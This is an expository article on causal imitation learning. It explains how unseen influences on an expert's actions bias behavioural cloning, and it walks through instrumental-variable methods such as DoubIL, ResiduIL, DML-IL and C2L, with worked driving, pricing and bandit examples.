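# Imitating experts whose behaviour has unseen causes: drivers, recommender users and authors of text

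## Imitation learning and experts with unseen influences

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone who already performs it. Engineers use it when good behaviour is easier to show than to specify, as in driving. A recording contains what the sensors or logs picked up and what the person did next, but seldom everything that influenced the person.

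A recording shows a car slowing down on a clear road. The driver may have braked to let a pedestrian cross after she raised a hand at the kerb, outside the camera's view. Or the brakes may have been sticky, so the car kept slowing after the driver released the pedal. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) uses the unseen gesture as an example, and *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) uses the sticky brakes. A self-driving system should brake for the gesture but should not reproduce the fault. However, the pixels and the deceleration can be identical in the two recordings, and then a program that only matches actions to pixels cannot tell them apart.

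### Learning from demonstrations

The *expert* is whoever produced the recorded behaviour. Despite the name, the expert may be maximising some reward but need not be, as Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*. A *demonstration*, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and actions, $s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots$, where each state is what the record holds about the situation at that moment. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the program has observed to an action, or to probabilities of actions.

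The simplest method is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a model to predict the recorded action from the recorded state, or from the whole history up to it. A common version minimises the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best policy by this measure outputs the average recorded action in each state. Cloning is a form of *offline imitation* because it uses only the expert's recordings.

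In offline imitation, the program trains on situations that the expert got into, but then meets situations that its own actions produce. One mistake can put it somewhere no demonstration covers, where it makes more. This weakness is well known and is unrelated to hidden influences. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that in the worst case, a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of its own. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of a hundred steps, that is up to ten mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors did not compound.

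Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), is the standard example of *on-policy imitation*, which trains on situations that the learner's own actions produce. It begins like cloning, with a policy fitted to the expert's demonstrations. The policy then acts, sometimes with the expert making some of the decisions in the early rounds, and the program stores every state reached. The expert labels each of those states with the action he would have taken there. The program adds the labelled states to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. The upper bound on the extra cost then grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$, provided that the expert could recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. Other on-policy methods don't need these labels, because they compare the policy's trajectories with the expert's. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with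 Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) analyses this approach alongside DAgger.

Compounding error is a case of *covariate shift*, a difference between the inputs seen in training and those seen in use. Vuorio and colleagues call it qualitatively different from hidden influences, since it arises even when the learner sees everything the expert saw. The two are easy to confuse in practice because both can make a car leave the road.

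### Drivers, recommender users and authors

In a single sentence, Swamy names three possible experts, which are an experienced driver, a recommender system user whom engineers want to model, and text scraped from the internet to train a large language model. His worked examples all involve vehicles, and he leaves applying the methods to recommender systems for later, so the list introduces the problem but is not evidence that the same failures occur in all three.

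For a driver, the state is what the car's cameras and other sensors record, and the action is steering, throttle and brake. The unseen factor may be a gesture or something the driver heard before setting out. Vuorio and colleagues, for example, describe drivers who know the weather forecast and slow down for ice that isn't visible on the road. The driver is an expert in the everyday sense, someone whose skill the engineers want the car to have.

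A recommender user is an expert only on her own choices. The state is the list of items on her screen and her logged history, and the action is a click, a skip or a purchase. The log leaves out why she clicked. She may be buying a present, or a friend may have told her about the film. The log can also include things she never chose, as when a video starts by itself and the system records it as watched. The aim is a model that clicks as she would, whether or not she chooses well, perhaps so that engineers can test a new ranking on it before showing it to people.

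With text, the expert is the author, although Swamy's list names the text itself. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict that token from the ones before it, which is behavioural cloning with the whole history as input. The author had things in view that the page does not show, such as a photograph, a table of results or the weather outside. For example, a product reviewer who writes "the left hinge" has seen the hinge. An author counts as an expert here even if they are wrong about everything, because they still supply demonstrations.

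*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes predicting an expert from acting in the expert's place. A model of the joint record can predict the expert under very broad conditions, even when it never sees what the expert knew. But choosing actions by sampling from the same model fails in general unless further assumptions hold. The paper also counts interactive language models among its recorded experts.

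### Finding the expert in a state and putting the expert there

Statisticians write $E[a \mid s]$ for the average action experts took when the record shows state $s$, and $E[a \mid do(s)]$ for the average action an expert would take if someone placed him in $s$. *Conditioning* on $s$ means treating it as evidence about its causes, while *intervening* on $s$, marked by $do$, means treating it as set from outside and so as no evidence about those causes.

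Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference between observing a value and setting it with a lawn sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. Someone who sees that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes learns something about the season, and so about how much rain has probably fallen. Someone who sets the timer to ten minutes learns nothing about either. The sprinkler may wet the pavement equally in both cases, but the two people should make different predictions of how slippery it is because they should expect different amounts of rain.

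The gap can be large enough to reverse an action. In an example with invented numbers, a pilot tries to fly a quadcopter along a straight line, and whenever it is off the line he steers back by half the distance. The craft starts on the line. A gust pushes it one metre left or right, with equal odds, and blows just as hard in the same direction during the next step. Whenever the record shows the craft one metre to the left, a leftward gust must have put it there and is still blowing. The pilot steers half a metre right and the wind pushes the craft a metre left, so the recorded movement, $E[a \mid s]$, is half a metre *left*.

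If we instead set the craft down one metre to the left of the line, whatever the wind is doing, the gust is as likely to blow right as left. Its effects cancel on average, leaving the pilot's own correction of half a metre to the right, which is $E[a \mid do(s)]$. Behavioural cloning fits the recorded average and so learns to steer away from the line. After the next step in the same leftward wind, the pilot would be 1.5 metres from the line and the cloned policy 2.5. Swamy and colleagues describe this pattern in their paper on correlated noise, where a learner that is already on the left learns to turn further left.

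The gust in this story is a *confounder*, an unrecorded factor that influences both the position, which the learner takes as input, and the movement, which it trains to predict. DAgger avoids the problem, in principle, because its labels come from asking the expert. A pilot asked what he would do one metre left of the line reports his intended correction, with no wind in it, and Swamy and colleagues note that averaging such answers gives $E[a \mid do(s)]$. They also say that an expert on call is unrealistic in many domains. It is hard to see how anyone would put such questions to the people who wrote a web-sized collection of text.

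Recording more variables does not always solve the problem of unseen influences. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the example of an imitator that has a wind reading but lacks the expert's own observations. When trained on all the recorded variables, it learns that the expert turns right when the reading points east, although an eastward gust caused both the reading and the turn.

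### What the expert used and what merely happened

Neither the gust nor the pedestrian's hand is in the record, but a good imitator should treat them differently. It should leave out the pilot's drift, because the pilot did not choose it. The driver braked deliberately in response to the hand, so the imitator should get information about the hand if it can.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, build their framework on this distinction. They split the hidden factor at time $t$ into $u_t^o$, which the expert observes, and $u_t^\varepsilon$, which the expert does not, and they assume that the recorded action is

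$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t^o) + u_t^\varepsilon .$$

The expert's policy $\pi_E$ responds to the state and to the part of the hidden factor that the expert knows. The recorded action is the policy's output plus the other part. The known part is *hidden context*, information that the expert used and the learner cannot observe directly. The other part is *correlated noise*, a disturbance that the expert did not choose and that affects recorded actions at several time steps. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis that uses the same framework, calls them privileged information and confounding noise.

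Their example is airline pricing. Airline staff set profit margins, and a program has to learn pricing from the resulting fares. The staff know about seasonal patterns and about events that will fill the planes. The dataset omits both, so they are hidden context. Operating costs also affect the fare, but the staff do not know the current costs when they set the margin, so changes in cost are noise from their point of view. An imitator should therefore respond to the season as the staff do, but should not treat a fare that rose with costs as a decision to charge more.

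A factor's class depends on what the expert knew when acting. If the staff had seen the costs first and set prices accordingly, the costs would have been context. Likewise, a pilot who feels a gust and leans into it is using the wind as context.

Shao and colleagues turned the example into a small simulation in which the state is the profit and the action is the price. A cost increase lowers the profit that the learner sees and raises the price that it has to predict, so a cloned policy attributes the price rise to low profit when higher costs caused it. They trained several methods on 40 trajectories of 500 steps each. Cloning from the current state earned an average reward close to that of a random policy, and cloning from the history did no better, although the history contains clues about the season. A method that removed only the noise earned some reward. Their own method came closest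 to the expert. It uses earlier history as an instrument (a recorded variable that shifts the learner's input but is independent of the confounder) and also infers the season from that history. However, they wrote the expert's pricing rule by hand and chose the noise, which affects the price ten times as strongly as it affects the profit. The simulation shows that the mechanism can ruin a cloned policy, but not how strong the mechanism is in real fares.

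Hidden context can cause errors in more than one way. Suppose that in one out of ten recorded scenes that look alike to the camera, a pedestrian was gesturing and the driver braked. A cloned policy that sees only the scene will brake one time in ten, whether or not anyone is there. It lacks information the driver had, but the gesture is not yet a confounder, because it influenced the driver's action and not the policy's input. It becomes one when the input includes the car's speed, because the driver had already begun to slow in response to the gesture. Speed is then evidence of the gesture, or of ice in the example from Vuorio and colleagues, and that evidence is reliable as long as a driver who knows about the ice is choosing the speed. Once the policy drives, it wrongly treats its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice. This error leads to latching, in which the policy repeats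 its own past action as if the expert had chosen it.

### Noise that averages out

An unseen influence on the action does not always mislead the learner. Swamy and colleagues prove that, when the noise is additive, the action cloning learns for a state $s$ differs from what the expert would do if placed in that state by exactly $E[u \mid s]$, the average disturbance $u$ over the recorded moments in that state. If that average is zero in every state, cloning recovers the expert's intended action.

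In the quadcopter example, the learner can recover the pilot's rule if each gust lasts only one step. The craft may still be a metre to the left because of a leftward gust, but the next gust is equally likely to blow left or right. Over many such moments, the recorded movement averages half a metre to the right, which is the pilot's own rule. Because the gusts add noise, the learner needs more recordings before the average settles. A policy that reproduces the whole spread of recorded actions, and not just their average, will also reproduce this noise.

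A disturbance that always pushes the same way does not cancel out. If every recorded car's steering pulls two degrees to the right, the pull is in every demonstration, and Shao and colleagues treat any such constant as part of the expert's policy. No one could tell from the recordings whether the car pulled right or the driver liked to keep right.

Persistence alone does not cause confounding either. Suppose a faulty logger adds the same error to the recorded steering angle for several seconds, while the car follows the true angle. The error does not affect the car's position, so the disturbance still averages to zero for a policy that takes only the position as input. If the policy also takes the logged steering angles from the past few seconds, the same error appears in both the input and the target, which causes confounding.

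## Correlated noise in recorded actions

The gust in the quadcopter example altered both the craft's position and the movement that followed. Swamy and colleagues describe such temporally correlated noise with two equations:

$$s_t = \mathcal{T}\big(s_{t-1},\ \pi_E(s_{t-1}) + u_{t-1} + u_{t-2}\big)$$

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t) + u_t + u_{t-1}$$

The function $\mathcal{T}$ takes a state and an action and gives the next state. Each disturbance $u$ is independent of the others, has mean zero, and enters two consecutive actions. The term $u_{t-1}$ appears in both equations because it is part of the previous action, which moved the craft to $s_t$, and also part of $a_t$.

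The equations assume that the noise adds to the action, that it lasts for exactly two actions, and that the expert does not react to it. The paper's examples fit these assumptions to different degrees. A rise in the cost of raw materials adds to the price of a product, whatever margin the seller chose. In another example, a second condition, such as fever, affects whether an intensive-care patient receives a treatment. The patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, so the fever cannot simply add to the doctor's intention. Sticky brakes also fit poorly, because they stick only after the driver has pressed them, whereas the equations treat each new disturbance as independent of the past.

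### A car near the centre of its lane

The following example is invented and comes from none of the papers. A car is $s_t$ metres to the left of the centre of its lane, with negative values for the right. At each step the driver steers back by half the distance, and gusts add to the movement:

$$a_t = -0.5\,s_t + u_t + u_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t$$

The gusts are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. Putting the first equation into the second gives $s_{t+1} = 0.5\,s_t + u_t + u_{t-1}$. The position $s_t$ already contains $u_{t-1}$ in full, so the covariance between them is 1, while $u_t$ is new and has no covariance with $s_t$. If $V$ is the long-run variance of the position, then

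$$V = 0.25\,V + 2 + 2(0.5)(1), \quad\text{so}\quad V = 4.$$

Behavioural cloning with a straight-line policy learns the slope $\mathrm{Cov}(a_t, s_t)/V$, which is $(-0.5 \times 4 + 1)/4 = -0.25$, so the clone steers back half as hard as the driver did. In the quadcopter example, the wind reversed the pilot's correction in the record. Here it only weakens the driver's correction, but more data won't restore the correction to its full strength.

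If the clone drives under the same gusts, the position follows $s_{t+1} = 0.75\,s_t + u_t + u_{t-1}$. Its variance satisfies $V = 0.5625\,V + 2 + 1.5$, which gives 8, twice the driver's. The same algebra shows that, in this example, cloning halves a correction of any size. A second clone trained on recordings of the first would have a slope of $-0.125$ and a variance of 16.

### The previous state as an instrument

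To recover the driver's rule, the learner needs variation in $s_t$ that is independent of the gust $u_{t-1}$. The car's position one step earlier provides it, because the car was already there when the gust began.

An instrument must be independent of the confounder, shift the learner's input, and affect the action only through that input. In the equations, $s_{t-1}$ meets all three conditions. It contains gusts only up to $u_{t-2}$, while $a_t$ contains $u_t$ and $u_{t-1}$. It also helps determine $s_t$, and the expert responds only to the current state. Swamy remarks that economists often spend many pages defending an instrument, whereas here the order of events in time provides one.

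That is true only if the noise has ended early enough and the expert does not use the past. Suppose a driver steers partly by how fast the car has been drifting, but the record holds positions and not speeds. The earlier position then affects his action directly, so the third condition fails. Recording the drift as part of the state would fix this.

With the instrument in hand, the derivation is short. Subtract the expert's intended action from the recorded one and average over all the moments that share a previous state:

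$$E[a_t - \pi_E(s_t) \mid s_{t-1}] = E[u_t + u_{t-1} \mid s_{t-1}] = 0$$

The first equality needs the noise to be additive. The second needs it to be independent of the previous state. Had we averaged over moments that share the *current* state, $E[u_{t-1} \mid s_t]$ would have remained, which is the bias in cloning. The learner doesn't know $\pi_E$, so it looks for a policy $\pi$ that satisfies the same condition:

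$$E[a_t - \pi(s_t) \mid s_{t-1}] = 0 \quad \text{for every } s_{t-1}$$

This is a *moment condition*, a requirement that a certain average be zero. Here, the policy's errors must average to zero wherever the car was one step earlier. Anyone with the recordings can check a candidate policy without measuring the wind. The expert's policy always passes, but others may also pass if the previous state is too weakly related to the current one. Recovering the expert's policy therefore also requires that no other candidate passes.

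For a straight-line policy $\pi(s) = b\,s$ in the lane example, the condition becomes $b = \mathrm{Cov}(a_t, s_{t-1})/\mathrm{Cov}(s_t, s_{t-1})$. The denominator is $0.5 \times 4 + 1 = 3$, where the 1 comes from the gust $u_{t-2}$, which affects both positions. The numerator is $-0.5 \times 3 = -1.5$, since neither gust in $a_t$ affects $s_{t-1}$. So $b = -1.5/3 = -0.5$, which is the driver's slope.

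Economists call this *instrumental-variable regression* and often do it in two stages. The first stage predicts the current position from the previous one, which gives $0.75\,s_{t-1}$. The second regresses the recorded action on that prediction. The prediction doesn't depend on the latest gust, so the second stage doesn't count the gust's effect as steering.

Curved policies need more than the predicted position. Suppose a driver ignores errors of a metre or less, and from some earlier position the car is equally likely to end up at the centre or two metres out. The average position is one metre, where he does nothing, yet half the time he will steer. The learner therefore has to consider the whole range of positions that could have followed. Swamy and colleagues do this by minimising

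$$E_{s_{t-1}}\Big[\big(E[a_t - \pi(s_t) \mid s_{t-1}]\big)^2\Big].$$

The objective averages the errors that share a previous state, which removes the noise, and then squares each average, whereas cloning squares every error before averaging. The paper offers two algorithms for this objective.

### DoubIL and ResiduIL

DoubIL does imitation learning twice and needs a simulator. It first clones the expert in the ordinary way. The clone does not correctly represent the expert's intentions, but the next step only needs it to predict the recorded actions, including the effects of gusts, which it does well. For each recorded state $s_{t-1}$, the program draws an action from the clone and runs the simulator for one step to get a fresh state $\tilde{s}_t$, which the car might have reached from $s_{t-1}$ in a different gust. It then fits a second policy to the fresh states, each paired with the recorded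 action $a_t$. The fresh state does not contain $u_{t-1}$, which is still present in the recorded action.

The result depends on the loss used in the second fit. The algorithm printed in the paper fits the recorded action to the fresh state by ordinary regression. In the lane example this gives a slope of about $-0.28$, hardly better than cloning, because the fresh state contains a simulated gust that the recorded driver never responded to. The appendix describes a different loss, which solves the problem. For each starting state, it averages the policy's output over several fresh states (four in LunarLander and eight in Ant, two of the test environments) and compares the average with the recorded action. It uses two independent sets of fresh states because the gradient of a squared average is a product of two averages, and estimating both from the same set would bias it. In the lane example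 this loss is smallest at $-0.5$.

ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains the policy $\pi$ against a second function $f$, which receives only the previous state and has to predict the policy's error. Both share one payoff:

$$L(\pi, f) = E\big[2\,(a_t - \pi(s_t))\,f(s_{t-1}) - f(s_{t-1})^2\big]$$

Training adjusts $f$ to raise the payoff and $\pi$ to lower it. Suppose the policy's average error after some previous state is $m$. The payoff there is $2mf - f^2$, which is greatest when $f = m$. It then equals $m^2$, the squared average error that the learner wanted to minimise.

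Suppose the game in the lane example starts from the clone. If the car was four metres to the left one step ago, it is now three metres to the left on average. The recorded action then averages 1.5 metres to the right, but the clone's action averages only 0.75, so $f$ learns to predict a shortfall of 0.75 metres. The next updates to $\pi$ make it steer back harder, which reduces the shortfall. When its slope reaches $-0.5$, the previous position no longer predicts any error, and the game settles.

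Swamy and colleagues alternate small updates to the two functions. Each update uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which damps the circling common in such games. In one of their three environments, they also keep a small cloning term in the loss.

### The strength of the instrument

A policy that nearly satisfies the moment condition may still be some way from the expert's. Swamy and colleagues bound the cost. Let $\epsilon$ be the root-mean-square of the policy's average errors given the previous state, and let $J$ be the total expected reward over $T$ steps, with each reward between $-1$ and 1. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state,

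$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le c\,\kappa\,\epsilon\,T^2.$$

The constant $c$ measures how much a small change in the intended action shifts the distribution of noisy actions, and equals one half for standard normal noise. The term $\kappa$ measures the weakness of the instrument. It is the largest ratio, among the policies considered, of the true error on the expert's states to the error visible through the instrument.

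If the previous state determined the current one completely, $\kappa$ would be 1. In the lane example it is 4/3, because the correlation between successive positions is 3/4. If the noise lasts longer, the learner must use an older state as its instrument, and each further step back halves the correlation and doubles $\kappa$. With a position from ten steps ago, $\kappa$ is about 683, so a policy could be badly wrong even if the error in estimating the averages is tiny. Swamy and colleagues used 1,000 runs of 200 steps to compute an upper bound on $\kappa$ for a simulated brick sliding on a frozen lake, and this bound also grew with the duration of the noise.

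The bound is very loose. In the lane example, a policy with a slope of $-0.49$ drives almost exactly like the driver, with a position variance of 4.08 compared with the driver's 4. Yet over 100 steps, the bound guarantees only that the policy loses at most 100 points of reward, half the largest possible loss. The bound is more useful for showing what makes the problem hard than for predicting performance.

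It also assumes that the learner will meet the same kind of noise as the expert. Swamy and colleagues note that on a calmer day the learned policy would probably fly straighter than the pilot. The guarantee carries over to different noise only if the recordings cover every part of the state space that the policy will reach.

Comparing the two kinds of policy tests for correlated noise. With unlimited data, the cloned policy minus the instrument-based one equals $E[u \mid s]$, the bias in cloning. In the lane example the difference is $0.25\,s$, so when the car is two metres to the left, the gusts are pushing it a further half metre left on average. Swamy and colleagues used the difference to map the states of a lunar-landing game in which the noise had most influence. But a large difference is evidence of correlated noise only if the instrument is valid, which the test can't establish.

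### Results with noise added to simulators

Swamy and colleagues tested their methods in three simulated environments: LunarLander, a landing game; HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; and Ant, a four-legged walker. The expert in each was a program trained by reinforcement learning. At every step, the researchers added two disturbances to the expert's action, one new and one saved from the step before, so the data matched the two-action model exactly. The noise was Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in LunarLander, 3 in HalfCheetah and 2 in Ant. They also simplified LunarLander by using the same ground every time and removing the lander's legs, whose joint positions were missing from the recorded state.

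Over four runs per method, DoubIL and ResiduIL both came closer to the expert's intended actions than cloning did. In LunarLander, the gap was widest when there was little data. In HalfCheetah and Ant, both methods nearly matched the expert's reward once they had enough demonstrations, while cloning did significantly worse. Their policies also predicted the expert better than cloning did on states from runs without noise, for which there is no simple theoretical guarantee.

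These experiments support the algebra and show that neural networks can solve the moment condition in tasks with many moving joints. But the researchers chose the size and duration of the noise, and the experts were programs that could not sense it. The experiments include no recordings of people, so they do not estimate how much correlated noise a human pilot's or driver's data contains.

### DML-IL: older history and hidden context

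Real wind usually lasts more than two steps. Shao and colleagues allow for longer-lasting noise and for hidden context. Their algorithm, DML-IL, is named after double machine learning, a technique that limits how much errors in a first estimate affect a second one. DML-IL assumes that the noise is independent of its earlier value after $k$ steps, where $k$ is called the *horizon*. The instrument is $h_{t-k}$, the whole history of states and actions up to $k$ steps ago.

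The learner can't copy a policy that depends on something it never sees. It aims instead for $\pi_h(h_t)$, the average of what the expert would intend, given the history so far. The moment condition keeps its form:

$$E[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0$$

The noise drops out because it is independent of anything $k$ steps old. The hidden context remains to the extent that it can be inferred from the history, as the airline's seasons can.

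DML-IL first trains a model that takes the old history and generates possible continuations up to the present. It then trains the policy on the generated histories, much as DoubIL uses fresh states. This works only if the program draws the history separately from the action the policy has to predict. A model that accurately generated the two together would reproduce their shared noise.

The bound on lost reward becomes $T^2(c\,\epsilon\,\nu + 2\delta)$. Again, $\epsilon$ is the error in the moment condition. $\nu$ replaces $\kappa$ and never decreases as $k$ grows, and $\delta$ measures how much of the context the history fails to reveal. More data can reduce $\epsilon$ but not $\delta$.

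Besides the airline simulation, Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on Ant, HalfCheetah and a one-legged robot called Hopper. Each robot had to match a target speed that changed during the run. The expert saw the target, but the recordings omitted it. They rescaled the recorded positions by the target speed so the history would contain a clue to it, then added noise to states and actions, with horizons from 1 to 20 steps. DML-IL earned the most reward of the learned policies on all three robots. ResiduIL removed the noise but had no information about the target speed. Cloning failed to learn a meaningful policy, with or without the history.

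DML-IL did worse when the noise stayed correlated over more steps. In the airline task with a horizon of 20, it did little better than ResiduIL, because the season drifted over about 30 steps and prices from 20 steps ago contained little information about the current season. The noise in that task was also very strong, with a standard deviation of 1 in the price, while the expert's decisions ranged only from $-1$ to 1.

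The method needs a value for $k$, which Shao and colleagues say generally cannot be confirmed from data. Any overestimate is valid but weakens the instrument. To test the effect of an underestimate, they set the true horizon to 10 and gave the algorithm smaller values. The rewards below are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert without noise scores 1.

| Horizon given to DML-IL (true value 10) | HalfCheetah | Airline pricing |
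|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

On HalfCheetah, an underestimate of four steps did little harm, but one more step halved the reward. On the pricing task, performance declined steadily from the start. The sudden drop is more worrying in practice, because an engineer who has guessed slightly too low gets no warning. Small differences in the HalfCheetah column mean little, since the standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.12 to 0.31. Results also depended on the solver: when Shao and colleagues replaced their regression method with two established alternatives, one did well on airline pricing, but both failed on Ant.

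### C2L: choosing the instrument from data

Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, try to use the recordings themselves to find a past state that is a valid instrument. They first let each disturbance affect three consecutive actions, rather than the two that DoubIL and ResiduIL assume, and both methods got much worse. In the lane example, if each gust lasts for three actions, cloning learns a slope of $-0.16$. The previous position is no longer a valid instrument, because it reflects a gust that is still blowing, and using it gives $-0.34$. The position two steps back gives the correct $-0.5$. The test for correlated noise compares $-0.16$ with $-0.34$, so it detects only about half of the real bias.

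Their framework, C2L, works back through the past states one at a time, treating each as a candidate instrument. For each candidate, it fits a policy that satisfies the moment condition and computes the residual, which is the recorded action minus the policy's output. It then tests whether the residual is independent of the candidate. The fit already makes the average residual zero for every value of the candidate, but independence also requires the residual's spread and shape to stay the same. A valid instrument passes this test, so C2L accepts the first candidate that passes and then trains a policy with a version of DoubIL or ResiduIL adapted to the older state.

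Zeng and colleagues prove that when all the relationships are linear and all the noise is Gaussian, every candidate passes the test, valid or not. The lane example is such a case. Fitting with the wrong instrument still makes the residual uncorrelated with the previous position, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are independent, so the slope of $-0.34$ would pass. If at least some of the noise is non-Gaussian, linear models become testable. For nonlinear relationships, the proof assumes that any wrong policy leaves a certain kind of visible dependence in the residual, which comes close to assuming that the test works.

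Zeng and colleagues evaluated C2L in LunarLander, HalfCheetah and Ant, using 10 to 50 expert trajectories, disturbances lasting three to seven steps, and seven noise distributions. With enough trajectories, C2L's test picked the right past state more than 80% of the time for every distribution, and about 90% of the time in HalfCheetah and Ant. Over five random seeds, its policies beat cloning, DoubIL and ResiduIL. The comparison favours C2L because the default noise lasted longer than DoubIL and ResiduIL allow. The researchers also warn that performance may fall when the pattern of confounding changes over time, for example if a steady wind becomes gusty.

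C2L relaxes the need to know how long the noise lasts, but still requires the noise to affect the action additively. The noise may affect the state in any way. Kaddour and colleagues single out additivity as a stronger assumption than related work makes. Shao and colleagues defend it for drones, where wind shifts the craft's position additively, and for prices, where costs add up in money. They concede that it is a poor fit for much of healthcare. Without additivity or another assumption in its place, the recordings generally give only upper and lower bounds on the expert's policy.

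### A pilot who feels the wind

Experienced pilots do react to wind. Suppose that the driver in the lane example feels the gust that is already blowing, $u_{t-1}$, and steers against it in full. Suppose also that the recording holds his steering alone, without the wind's push:

$$a_t = -0.5\,s_t - u_{t-1}$$

The wind still moves the car, but the driver's steering cancels the older gust, so the position follows $s_{t+1} = 0.5\,s_t + u_t$ and has a variance of only 4/3.

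The previous position is still independent of $u_{t-1}$, and regression with it as the instrument still gives a slope of $-0.5$, which correctly estimates the driver's response to his position. But the method also removes his response to the wind, which is part of his skill, as if it were noise. A car that steers by this rule alone therefore doesn't steer against the wind, and its variance is 4, three times the driver's.

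Cloning does better here, with a variance of 1.6 under the same gusts. It learns a slope of $-1.25$ because a car to the left of the centre has probably met a leftward gust, which the driver was steering right to counter. The confounded correlation was useful because the car's position was evidence about the wind.

The test for correlated noise doesn't distinguish this case from the earlier one. The two policies differ by $-0.75\,s$, which an engineer would interpret as a disturbance to remove. If the recording instead contains the car's whole sideways movement, the driver's compensation and the older gust cancel in the data. Both methods then learn $-0.5$ and the test shows no difference, although the learned policy still lacks the driver's response to the wind.

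A policy that also receives the previous position can do better. In the driver's recordings, $s_t - 0.5\,s_{t-1}$ is exactly the gust he felt, so the policy can calculate the gust and steer against it. The formula is correct only if the driver was steering one step earlier. If the policy was steering, and steered differently, the formula counts the policy's own error as part of the gust.

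## Context that the expert sees and the learner does not

A driver who reacts to a gust of wind is acting on context that the learner does not see. A cloned policy that takes the history as input learns to infer such context from the expert's past actions. But once the policy chooses the actions itself, the past actions are no longer evidence of that context.

### The prize-or-frog problem

Ortega and colleagues reduce the problem to a single choice. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and he opens that box. The recordings show which box he opened and what was inside, but not what he was told.

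Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that the expert opens. In the recordings $P(a \mid \theta)$ is 1 if $a = \theta$ and 0 otherwise, and he opens each box half the time. A learner that copies him therefore picks a box at random, which is reasonable for a learner with no information. The mistake comes in the next step, when it predicts what the box contains. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

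This is correct when the expert opened the box. But if the learner chose the box by flipping a coin and applies the same formula, it predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

Intervening replaces the expert's rule with a rule $q(a)$ that does not depend on where the prize is. The same calculation then gives

$$P(\theta \mid do(a)) = \frac{q(a)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} q(a)\,P(\theta')} = P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

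The factor $q(a)$ cancels because it is the same for both prize locations. The learner should still expect a prize half the time, and it can learn more only by opening the box.

Conditioning and intervening give the same prediction if the learner can see $\theta$, because the choice then gives it no new information. The calculation also depends on the causal order. If a host waited for the choice and then put the prize in the chosen box, the choice would determine where the prize was. Recordings of the two games would look the same, so the learner needs to know whether the choice or the placement of the prize came first.

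### Five arms and unreliable feedback

In the two-box problem the expert never finds a frog, so the recordings don't show a learner what to do if it finds one. Ortega and colleagues therefore also use a *multi-armed bandit*, a row of levers, or arms, of which one is best. In their paper on unobserved contexts, Swamy and colleagues study a version in which one of $K = 5$ arms is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which arm is correct, but pulls a different one with probability $\epsilon_{exp}$. Feedback is positive for the correct arm and negative for the others, but the signal flips with probability $\epsilon_{obs}$. The learner sees the pulls and the feedback, but not the correct arm $c$.

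With unlimited recordings, a policy that clones the expert from the history $h_t$ learns

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_c p(c \mid h_t)\,\pi_E(a_t \mid c).$$

It pulls each arm as often as the expert would, averaged over the possible correct arms. The weight $p(c \mid h_t)$ is the policy's *belief* that arm $c$ is correct. For an observer of the expert, the right belief is

$$p_{\text{off}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c) \prod_{i<t} \pi_E(a_i \mid c)\, P(o_i \mid a_i, c),$$

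where $o_i$ is the feedback on pull $i$. For a learner that made the pulls itself, it is

$$p_{\text{on}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c) \prod_{i<t} P(o_i \mid a_i, c).$$

The only difference is the factor $\pi_E(a_i \mid c)$, which treats each past pull as the expert's choice. Cloning always learns the version with this factor, because the expert made every pull in the training data. Acting on $p_{\text{on}}$ means sampling a possible correct arm from the belief, then doing what the expert would do if that arm were correct. This is *Thompson sampling*, a standard method for exploring bandits.

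Take an invented case in which the expert errs 10% of the time and the feedback 20% of the time. The learner starts with a belief of 0.20 in each arm, happens to pull arm 1 and gets negative feedback. If arm 1 is correct, the expert would pull it with probability 0.9 and get negative feedback with probability 0.2, which multiply to 0.18. If some other arm is correct, the numbers are 0.025 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.02. There are four other arms, so the clone's belief in arm 1 becomes

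$$\frac{0.18}{0.18 + 4 \times 0.02} \approx 0.69.$$

Without the factors for the pull, the belief in arm 1 is $0.2/(0.2 + 4 \times 0.8) \approx 0.06$. The feedback was evidence against arm 1, yet the clone's belief in that arm more than tripled. The clone pulls arm 1 again with probability 0.63, compared with 0.08 for a learner with the correct belief.

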